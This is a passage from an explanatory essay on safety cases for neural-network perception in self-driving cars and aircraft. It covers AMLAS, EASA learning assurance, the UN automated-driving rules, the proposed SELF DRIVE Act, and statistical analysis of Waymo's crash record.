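In the second stage, engineers translate the requirements into a form they can test a network against, and claim that the translation keeps the original meaning. They can support this claim with a review by experts, or by simulating a car whose detector only just meets the translated requirements. For the stop signs, the York team choose mean average precision, a standard score between 0 and 1 that combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. They require at least 0.90. A detector that never raised a false alarm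 but found the sign in only 92% of frames would score about 0.92, so it would pass but fail the original requirement of 95%. The engineers therefore also have to show that meeting their threshold satisfies the three requirements from the first stage. The network must maintain its score in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

The third claim is that the data is sufficient. Much of the argument depends on it, because Paterson and colleagues treat the data as an encoding of the specification. They ask that the images be relevant to the place where the car will drive, that the labels be accurate, that each kind of sign appear often enough, and that the set cover the listed conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obstruction and damage have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. The data should include every combination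 that can occur. Adding one more condition with four levels would raise the total to 6,912.

The images used as evidence in the example come from a different camera, though one with the same resolution and comparable performance. They show German roads, but the car will drive in Britain, so the team must remove signs that British roads don't have. Too few images showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. A reviewer could object that removing the irrelevant signs doesn't correct for the position of the rest, since German signs mostly stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left.

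In the fourth stage, the developers argue that they chose a suitable type of network and trained it sensibly, and they support this with a log of their decisions and reasons. In the example, they choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, because others have used it successfully for driving. They start with the weights of a network from a driverless truck because the scenes are similar. Training involves chance, so they train many candidates, discard those that fail the requirements on a set of test images, and pick the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. These are good reasons to expect a decent detector, but they don't explain how the chosen network tells a stop sign from anything else.

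In the fifth stage, testers try the network on images not used in its development, to support the claim that it still meets its requirements. They include difficult combinations, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. They can sometimes add a mathematical proof. For example, the tool DeepCert can prove that simulated fog below a certain density doesn't change the network's answer for any test image. In the team's illustration, the score drops below 0.90 once the fog passes 0.5 on the tool's scale, so the developers must argue that the car won't normally meet thicker fog than that.

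The last claim is that the network remains safe once it is in the car. The car's computer may store the weights less precisely than the computers that trained the network, so the testers repeat their checks on the car's hardware. Engineers must then watch for violations of the requirements on the road, and for changes that make the requirements out of date. Paterson and colleagues give an example from medicine, where a team had applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Using the system in clinics revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis, in which the system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue.

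One group has published a full AMLAS argument for a wildfire alert system, and another for emergency braking that detects pedestrians. But the method mainly suits networks that learn perception or prediction from labelled examples before they go into service, and it needs other guidance to cover the rest of the system. It would be hard to apply to an end-to-end driving network, because the first stage would have to assign the network the safety requirements of the whole car, and there would be no separate stop-sign output to score.

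### Where likelihood replaces design

Up to the second stage, the York argument resembles the one for the hot-water boiler. If the figures for speed and braking are right, a sign detected at 80 metres leaves enough room to stop at every junction, including untested ones. The arguments differ in how they support the next claim, that the trained network meets its requirements. The boiler's designer could support the corresponding claim by checking the program's output for all 1,024 possible readings. AMLAS supports the claim about the network with sufficient data, a sensible training process and good test results. These make it likely that the network will detect the next sign, but a network can have all three and still miss it.

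How likely this is depends on how the testers chose their images. Suppose they pick 1,000 stop signs at random from the roads where the car will drive, and the detector misses 30. They can then be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 4% of the signs on those roads. This inference is sound and requires no knowledge of how the network works. But it describes the signs as a group, so it gives no reason to expect the detector to recognize any particular sign, and it stops being valid if the roads change.

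AMLAS doesn't provide quite this kind of evidence, because its final test deliberately includes a higher share of hard cases than the road does. This helps testers find weaknesses, but it means the share of signs missed in the test can't be used as an estimate of the share missed on the road. To estimate that, testers would have to know how often each hard condition occurs on the road and weight the results accordingly.

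The proof about fog is an exception, since it follows from the network's weights and would hold even if the developers had been careless. But it covers only foggier versions of the test images, and Paterson and colleagues say such methods don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift for generative AI. Traditional safety cases typically deduce the top claim from claims about components, while cases for AI tend to rely more on induction and statistics, because developers discover what a system can do only after training it. An inductive argument can still be a good one. The York example has both of the qualities that Jackson asks for in a safety case, since an outsider can audit it and it states its assumptions, down to the German road signs. But it gives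 no reason, drawn from the network itself, why the results should carry over to images unlike those in the tests.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version of this approach learning assurance, and developed it with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software. Aircraft developers traditionally picture their work as a V, going down from requirements to a working product and back up as they check the product against each level of the requirements. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a W-shaped process instead. In the first V, developers prepare the data, plan the training, train the network and evaluate it on held-back data. In the second, they transfer the network to the aircraft's computer, check that it still performs as well, and have the use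 of the data independently verified.

A maker could complete the W without explaining why the network works. Its steps require knowledge of the network's behaviour, including how well it performs on new data and when it fails. EASA treats explainability as a separate building block, and the project aimed partly to find out whether explainability could fill any gaps in learning assurance. So a maker who has finished the W might still have to give EASA some kind of explanation.

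The report with Daedalean is not binding. EASA released its first guidance for consultation in April 2021. The guidance covered only AI that assists a human, and EASA intended it as a basis for later rules. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a formal regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's technical standards, set up a joint group to develop a standard for machine learning in aircraft.

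American researchers tried a different route in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They applied *Overarching Properties* to a neural network. This is the proposed basis for certification from which Bloomfield and Rushby took intent, correctness and innocuity. The researchers' hypothetical system keeps an aircraft's nose lined up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. The network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A failure could be catastrophic, so the researchers assumed the strictest level of assurance.

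The network is tiny, with about 2,300 adjustable weights, less than a hundredth of the number in NVIDIA's steering network. The camera units reduce each image to 128 numbers before the network receives it. Innocuity, which requires that anything the requirements don't call for must be harmless, needed more adjustment than any other part of the argument. Paul and colleagues write that a designer can't always identify the parts of a neural network and trace them to requirements, and so can't go through them one at a time. They ask the designer to list every way the component could contribute to a hazard, and then show that a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output deals with each one.

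A network might give a wrong answer for an ordinary image that differs from its training data. The component cannot detect this, so the design uses three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management system must report a failure if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. This helps when the networks make different errors. If darkness causes the same error in all three, their results may agree on a wrong position, and the system will not report a failure. In the version without a pilot, something else must also be able to take over the steering.

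Paul and colleagues conclude that if every failure on the list has a remedy, no part of the component can cause unacceptable harm. This follows if the list is complete, but they concede that completeness is hard to prove for systems in real-world environments. Their approach asks the designer to justify the list instead of explaining the network. It therefore permits a network that nobody can explain, and whether the arguments could include "some degree of design explainability" is a question they leave open. The study is research and doesn't represent FAA policy.

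### The United Nations rules for self-driving vehicles

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two matching texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before it goes on sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* lists safety management throughout the system's life and credible testing among the main requirements.

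Both centre on the safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, defines it as "a structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The draft did not set a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that wrote the rules said the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

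The global text sets broad requirements for coverage. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, and the manufacturer must test it in simulation, on a track and on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* divides performance into normal situations, critical situations and failures, and also covers how far to trust a simulation. A manufacturer can learn from this which kinds of situation to consider, but not how many examples of each would be enough.

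None of these elements requires an explanation of how a network reaches its outputs, so a manufacturer could probably comply without one. Much would depend on the approval authority, because assessors would have to decide for themselves what counts as safe enough. A lenient assessor could accept an argument based on test results alone, and a strict one could refuse it.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries that belong to the relevant agreement. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object, and a country that objects won't have to apply it. The global technical regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly either. Countries that voted for it must start the process of turning it into national law. China's representative told the working party in January that a national regulation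 would build on the global draft with more detailed provisions.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through management processes. This approach suits software that changes often, because inspectors can examine how a company manages its data, training and updates without starting again for every version. It would also move regulators further from asking why any particular network works.

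### A safety case in American law

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill in the US Congress, would prohibit companies from selling an automated driving system without a safety case. The case would have to contain claims, arguments and evidence for the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The manufacturer would have to describe the system's hardware and software, intended operating conditions, engineering methods and hazard analysis, and report how well the system performs and the criteria used to judge its performance.

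Two clauses require an "explanation", one of how the system "anticipates and responds to any potential crash" and the other of how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, including detecting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users and responding appropriately. (The second clause cites the wrong paragraph for the list.) A manufacturer could answer both by describing the sensors, the stages between detection and braking, and the test results. That would explain what the system does but could leave out why the trained parts do it correctly. The manufacturer chooses the methods and the criteria, and must hand over the safety case only if the Secretary of Transportation requests it. But the Secretary could ask for more, because the bill allows regulations on what a safety case must contain and requires a safety standard by 30 September 2027.

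Representative Bob Latta introduced the bill on 5 February 2026, and five days later a subcommittee sent it to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11. CongressDocket, an unofficial record, lists no later step. *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) reports that Latta presented the bill as a way to answer open questions about public safety. Debbie Dingell, who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted against it. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported concerns about insufficient data and about federal rules overriding state ones. In January, the Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, had told the subcommittee that it had "grave concerns" about the plan's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". These critics mostly dispute who should regulate self-driving cars, and the wording of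 the safety-case clause has drawn less attention.

The US government is also working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such rules would give a safety case a more definite goal. An inspector could check compliance with some of them from outside the car, without an explanation of the software.

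### Nobody can fully specify what the network must perceive

Recognising a stop sign is one of the easiest perception tasks. The law fixes the sign's shape, colours and wording, so an engineer can specify the object. But no engineer can specify all the camera images that contain one, because signs can be bent, faded, covered in stickers or half hidden by a hedge. Nor can anyone specify all the images that only seem to contain one, such as those of an advertising board with a stop sign printed on it. Pedestrians are harder still, because there is no complete description of the object either. A critic can therefore ask what specification the developers of a pedestrian detector have shown it to meet.

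Supporters can answer that people can judge individual cases without a general rule. A person can nearly always tell whether an image contains a pedestrian. Each judgment, recorded as a label, specifies the correct answer for one image, and a million labels give testers a great deal to test against. They can also argue that the difficulty of writing a complete specification comes from the task. Nobody could write one for a hand-written pedestrian detector either, so a rule against components without a complete specification would exclude nearly all machine vision from safety-critical work, whether or not it involved learning.

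This is a good defence of testing, but it leaves the specification incomplete. People can label only the images that somebody has collected, using categories that somebody has chosen. Uber's software in Tempe kept switching between categories when it detected a woman walking with her bicycle. A data set can have perfect labels and equal numbers of every category and still contain no scene like that.

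Bloomfield and Rushby would accept excluding much of machine vision. The two sides agree more than they seem to about what AMLAS can show, but they disagree about whether a machine should go into service when no simpler component can keep it safe.

### Nobody can prove that the data covers the dangers

The 1,728 combinations in the York example include only conditions that someone thought of. They omit snow, for example, and a low sun behind the sign combined with glare from a wet road. Paul and colleagues expect the conditions a component may meet to be unbounded for most practical purposes. They acknowledge this limit by requiring the runway network's training data to cover only "all known" variations that could affect its output.

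Even good coverage doesn't guarantee good performance. Night images made up a quarter of the runway network's training data, the same share as morning, afternoon and overcast images. Yet the network's test error on night images was more than four times its error in any other condition. The developers could see this because they tested each condition separately, and readers would not have known it from the overall average alone.

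Paterson and colleagues don't claim complete coverage, and say that nobody can supply every possible input. They say developers should search for difficult cases, including those that are hard for human drivers or have caused earlier autonomous systems to fail, and should keep searching once the car is on the road. Many designers add a filter that rejects inputs unlike the training data before they reach the network. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check that inputs fall within the range the developers prepared the network for.

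These measures reduce the risk, but each has limits. The definition of an abnormal input is still unsettled for inputs as complicated as images, and a filter can't help with a normal-looking image that the network gets wrong. Monitoring has a more basic difficulty, because a car that has missed a stop sign usually has no other evidence that the sign was there. A map of known signs would reveal the mistake, much as a map of signals helped the simulated trains in the work on certified control. Without such an independent source, developers may learn of a gap only from a near miss or a crash.

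### Nobody has agreed how good is good enough

The 95% of frames and the score of 0.90 are illustrations, and no standard sets them. Paterson and colleagues list three open questions: how to choose precise safety metrics, how to justify the data requirements, and how to keep the evidence valid throughout the system's life. Paul and colleagues would like to assign networks a probability of failure, as engineers do for ordinary sensors, but don't yet know how. In the meantime, each manufacturer can propose its own pass mark, perhaps when it already knows its network's score, so two cars could pass with very different detectors.

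The best reply is that the right threshold depends on the rest of the system. Detecting a stop sign in 95% of frames may be enough for a car that also has a map of every stop sign, but far too low for a car that relies on its camera alone, so no single figure would suit both. Committees also used judgement to set many of the requirements in conventional standards, including the 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software. An assessor can limit abuse by requiring the manufacturer to derive each threshold from the needs of the whole vehicle and fix it before the final test.

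Testing on images works for a stop-sign detector, whose errors are common enough to count. A thousand signs are enough to show that it misses no more than about 4%. If the acceptable rate is one missed sign in 20,000, testers need about 60,000 signs without a miss to be 95% confident that the detector meets it, and they would have to repeat the test whenever the developers retrained the network. For the whole car, the rate that matters is how often it kills or injures someone, and those events are much rarer than missed signs. No collection of test images can establish that rate, so manufacturers also cite the distance their cars have driven and how few people they have hurt.

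## The case for relying on a record of safe operation

A company whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles and hurt few people can make a much simpler argument than a safety case. It can argue that its cars crash less often than human drivers do, whatever happens inside the network. Supporters of the fourth response think that a long enough record like this can replace a design rationale. They add that if a machine is safer than what it replaces, holding it back until somebody can explain it leads to avoidable deaths.

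### Medicines and human drivers

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque medical AI by pointing out that much of medicine is already opaque. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser since the middle of the twentieth century without being sure why it works. London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a careful trial can be a better guide than a plausible explanation. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, for reasons that seemed sound, but a large trial showed that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die.

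In 2018, the philosophers of computing Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a more general version, called computational reliabilism. On this view, people may trust a program that reliably produces correct results, even if nobody can follow how it works. Durán and Formanek list four grounds for thinking a program reliable: tests of the program, checks that its results survive small changes, expert judgement, and a history of successes and failures. Only the last is a record of operation, so they don't propose relying on a record alone.

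States license seventeen-year-olds to drive, although nobody can give a design rationale for how a person controls a car. An examiner watches the applicant drive for less than an hour, and the applicant may then drive a 1.5-tonne car past schools.

Waiting could lead to many avoidable deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby put American road deaths at about 35,000 a year. If driverless cars replaced every human driver and killed a tenth as many people, 3,500 would still die each year, but 31,500 would be saved. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public would surely reject those 3,500 deaths. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there kill about 3,200. An advocate of relying on the record can reply that a regulator should consider how many people die, not how much publicity the deaths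 attract. The robotaxi company Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

Developers of end-to-end driving go further and argue, as NVIDIA's team did in 2016, that designing a system to be explainable can make a car drive worse. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gave the example of a car that meets a large puddle and can either drive through it or move briefly into an empty oncoming lane. He argued that programmers can't easily write such trade-offs as rules, but a network can learn them from human driving. If he is right, insisting on rules that people can check may make a car more dangerous, even if its decisions are easier to justify.

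These are good arguments against demanding an explanation for its own sake, but they assume that somebody already knows the machine is safer, and the comparison with human drivers does little to show that. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, which makes a lifetime less than 880,000 miles. At the average American rate, someone who drives that far has about a 1% chance of being responsible for a death, so hardly any individual's record could show that they are a safe driver in this sense. People trust new drivers because other people have driven trillions of miles with much the same eyes, reflexes and fear of dying. A new kind of controller has no such history. A fault in one version of its software is also present in every car that runs it, whereas people make their mistakes separately.

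The comparison with medicines is closer, because a new drug also needs its own record. But London made that comparison on the condition that people use an opaque system only for the specific tasks on which its accuracy has been measured.

### How many miles a record needs

Suppose that a fleet's deaths happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance that nobody dies in m miles is then:

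chance of no deaths = e^(−λm)

To show that the fleet is safer than human drivers, a statistician starts by supposing that it isn't, and sets λ to the human rate. The distance is long enough when a fleet that bad would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

e^(−λm) = 0.05, so λm = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and m ≈ 3.0 / λ

In 2013 the American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.0 by this rate gives about 275 million miles, a figure that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made well known in 2016. Human drivers would be expected to kill three people over that distance. A fleet no safer than they are would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of killing nobody. If a fleet does kill nobody, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. This isn't the same as a 95% chance that it is safer, which would also depend on what they believed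 beforehand.

A death doesn't rule the fleet out, but it does raise the distance. If one person has died, the statistician needs the chance of at most one death to be 5%:

e^(−λm) × (1 + λm) = 0.05, so λm ≈ 4.74

That takes about 435 million miles. With two deaths, the bracket becomes 1 + λm + (λm)²/2, so λm rises to about 6.30 and the distance to about 578 million miles.

The same rule explains why medicine can rely on trials more easily. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. Recruiting 3,000 patients is much easier than driving 275 million miles, and other people have to share the road with the cars before anyone knows the result.

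In 2021 Jackson and colleagues used the 275-million-mile figure to argue that no company was close to statistical confidence. They called Waymo's claimed 20 million miles truly impressive but far too few. A fleet just as dangerous as human drivers would have had an 80% chance of covering that distance without a death. A person was also at the wheel for nearly all of those miles, since Waymo's cars drove only about 74,000 miles without one in 2020.

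Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June 2026. In the four areas it had listed six months earlier, the cars had added 92 million miles since December. They were covering more than 4 million miles a week, so the fleet would have passed the required 275 million within days. Whether that satisfies the rule depends on how deaths are counted.

### Deaths in crashes with Waymo's cars

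At least three people have died in crashes that involved one of Waymo's driverless cars. The first such crash was in San Francisco in January 2025. According to Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, a speeding vehicle hit six cars in a line at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. The crash killed a passenger in one of the other cars, and the Waymo was not blamed.

The second was in Tempe, Arizona, where Uber's test car had killed a pedestrian seven years earlier. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that September, and less than a second later another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off. Police searched for that driver. The account of what the Waymo was doing comes from the company. Its spokesperson said the car was turning right and giving way to a pedestrian.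 Waymo told the federal regulator the same and gave the car's speed as 8 mph, according to a copy of the report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

The third death came in August 2026, after the June mileage total. According to police, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, CBS News, 2026). *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a November crash involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries and that police were still investigating.

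Two people had died by the end of June 2026. If both deaths count against Waymo, the rule requires 578 million miles, and the company had driven less than half of that. If neither counts, the requirement is lower, and the company was within a week's driving of it.

Counting both deaths against Waymo is too harsh when the benchmark is 1.09, because that rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. The San Francisco crash involved seven vehicles. If seven companies had each owned one and counted the death, it would have been counted seven times. Assigning each death to the driver who caused it is closer to how the benchmark works, but it slightly favours Waymo because the benchmark includes some deaths that no driver caused. It also relies on judgements of fault that can depend on the company's own account. A better method is to count every fatal crash that involves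 a Waymo and compare the total with a human rate that counts involvement in the same way.

### Injuries and minor crashes

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a record can establish more about them. Waymo's comparison counts every crash in which one of its cars took part, whoever was at fault. The percentages and differences that the company publishes imply roughly these totals for the 271.3 million miles:

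| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo calculates the human figures from police records and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury figures for the 32% of injury crashes that Americans don't report to the police. It does not adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data don't include it. Waymo's advantage is greatest at junctions, where its cars were in 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404. The advantage is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

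In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an independent check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, and some described events such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Removing these and others left 736 crashes.

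Robotaxi companies had to report even the slightest contact, while people often report nothing. So three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They accepted an answer when two of them agreed, and discussed the remaining cases. They judged that 22% of the crashes were, or might have been, worth reporting. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

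Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that period. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven very few miles, their crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate. Overall, crashes that caused injuries were 81% rarer. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

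The choice of benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the crowded streets that its cars use most. The lower IIHS benchmark is therefore unfair to Waymo, but even by that standard its cars are in 47% fewer injury crashes, with 0.67 per million miles in the city by Waymo's own count.

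Teoh and colleagues have other reservations. Deciding which crashes a person would report is subjective. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt, although this can't explain why the cars crash less often. The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Human-driven newer cars with better safety equipment are a somewhat harder test. Waymo cites a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models.

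The share of Waymo's crashes that happened in the dark is not good evidence of a weakness in its safety record. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) called it unexpected that this share was 41%, against 27% for human drivers. But robotaxis may do more of their driving at night, and Teoh and colleagues warn against reading these shares as risks because nobody has the matching mileage figures.

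The IIHS data also provide a fairer benchmark for deaths. They count every human driver involved in a fatal crash, regardless of fault, and record 4,895 such involvements over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the study's 50 million Waymo miles would have produced about one fatal involvement. There were none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271.3 million miles, the human rate would produce about six fatal involvements. Waymo had two, and a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

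This rough calculation gives just under 95% confidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes. The benchmark isn't adjusted for the streets they use, so a better one could raise or lower that confidence. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths and says it hasn't driven enough miles for one. A 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't imply a 95% reduction in fatal ones. Two fatal crashes against a benchmark of six is a reduction of about two-thirds, though with numbers this small the true figure could be very different.

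### New software and new roads

Adding up miles makes sense only if the same system drove all of them. Jackson and colleagues, crediting Ben Sherman, write that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. Taken literally, this would make the record nearly useless. Even at 4 million miles a week, a new version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would replace it long before then.

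Waymo's comparison goes to the other extreme and combines every version that has driven without a human driver. The company says splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part for a firm conclusion, and that researchers also pool different makers' products when they study technologies such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much good the cars have done so far, but less so for predicting how the next version will behave, because one bad update could add a few crashes to a very large total without changing the average much.

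The results do at least suggest that Waymo has kept its cars safe through many software updates. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68% reduction with reductions of 64% in a 2017 study of Google's cars and 55% in a 2024 study by Waymo's researchers. The methods differ, so the comparison doesn't show a trend. The long record belongs more to the company's way of developing and releasing software than to any particular version. Trust in aviation's software guidelines has a similar basis.

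A safety record from some cities may not hold in a new one. When Waymo published its first results for Atlanta in June 2026, its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there, with 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, said that the consistency across locations supports the conclusions. This is good evidence that injury rates carry over from one warm American city to another, but none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have been expected to have only 1.2, so a fleet no better than them would have had a 30% chance of also having none.

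Waymo's cars have done less well on freeways. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). In November California ordered it to stop driving on freeways. Waymo said the order followed "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles to analyse, so the most impressive figures in the table could not have revealed this risk.

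*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in May, describes another recall, issued because the car might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. A fleet can drive a long way in Phoenix and Los Angeles without meeting many flooded lanes. London's condition for opaque medical systems applies here, since a record supports using a controller only for the tasks and places in which somebody has measured its performance. But nobody can tell from mileage alone which differences between an old place and a new one will matter.

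A record also gives investigators little help after something has gone wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The board's investigators need to know what the car detected, when it braked and whether it should have been going more slowly near a school, and the number of other children it has passed safely doesn't help them find out.

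### Waymo's own safety case

Waymo's record is a test of its whole operation, not of an unexplained network alone. Its cars combine cameras with radar and lidar. In December 2025 the company described driving software that it trains as a whole but that still produces explicit objects and road features between its stages, which other software can use to check the car's proposed path. Human staff can also give the car information remotely when it meets something confusing.

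Waymo justifies each release by checking the new version against acceptance criteria, not by relying on its record of safe operation. The criteria cover the vehicle, its driving behaviour and how the company runs the service. Waymo also prepares a safety case, which includes an explanation of the system, the test methods and the results. It describes the crash data as a later check on whether this process works, and says the data aren't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

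Some of the evidence for a release comes from simulation. In one study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Tests like this can show how the software handles deadly situations before the fleet has caused any deaths, but they cover only simulated versions of crashes that people have already had.

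None of this is a design rationale for the network's weights. But Waymo, the company with the strongest record of driverless operation, does not propose to replace justification with that record, which weakens any argument that cites Waymo to show that justification is unnecessary.

### One failure in a billion hours

For aircraft, the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate in practice through a record of safe operation. American regulators require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one over the combined lifetime of all aeroplanes of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that lifetime at between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so a critical system may fail at most about once in a billion hours.

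If a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby say that the chance of another n hours without a failure is about even. One way to obtain this result is to treat all failure rates as equally likely before the test. The chance of surviving the next m hours is then:

n / (n + m)

When m equals n, this probability is one half. Achieving even that for a billion hours of operation would take a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, it would still take more than a century. Meeting the rule for 95% confidence would take three times as long in either case.

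Human drivers set a low standard, which makes safety look easier to demonstrate for self-driving cars, but the test distances become impractical if the public wants much more than a small improvement. Showing that a car is ten times safer than human drivers takes 2.75 billion miles without a death, or about 13 years at 4 million miles a week. Showing that it is 100 times safer, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a widely accepted target, would take about 130 years at that rate.

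They also convert these targets to hourly rates to compare them with aviation, but appear to make an error. They give one death per billion miles at 25 mph as 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Driving a billion miles at that speed takes 40 million hours, so the rate should be 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Their conclusion still holds. Human driving causes nearly 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so a car 100 times safer would come close to the standard for aircraft, and one 1,000 times safer would do better than the standard requires.

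### What prior confidence in a design adds

As far as anyone can tell from the accident record, aircraft makers meet their standard without testing for 115,000 years. They start with a reason to think that the system has no dangerous faults, then test for faults they missed. Bloomfield and Rushby describe conservative Bayesian inference, the method that combines this reasoning with the test results. If engineers are, say, 95% confident in a design because of how they built and checked it, then after n hours without a failure they can expect another 10n hours without one.

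A short calculation shows where the tenfold gain comes from. Let p be the engineers' confidence, before any testing, that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If they are right, it will never fail dangerously. If they are wrong, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After n hours without a failure, the chance of m more is:

(p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(n + m))) / (p + (1 − p)e^(−λn))

Nobody knows λ, so the engineers use the value that gives the lowest answer, which is why the method is called conservative. The left-hand column below uses the earlier formula, n / (n + m), for people with no prior confidence.

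| Further hours without a failure | No prior confidence | 50% confident beforehand | 95% confident beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 50% | at least 83% | at least 99% |
| 10n | 9% | at least 60% | at least 96% |
| 100n | 1% | at least 52% | at least 95% |

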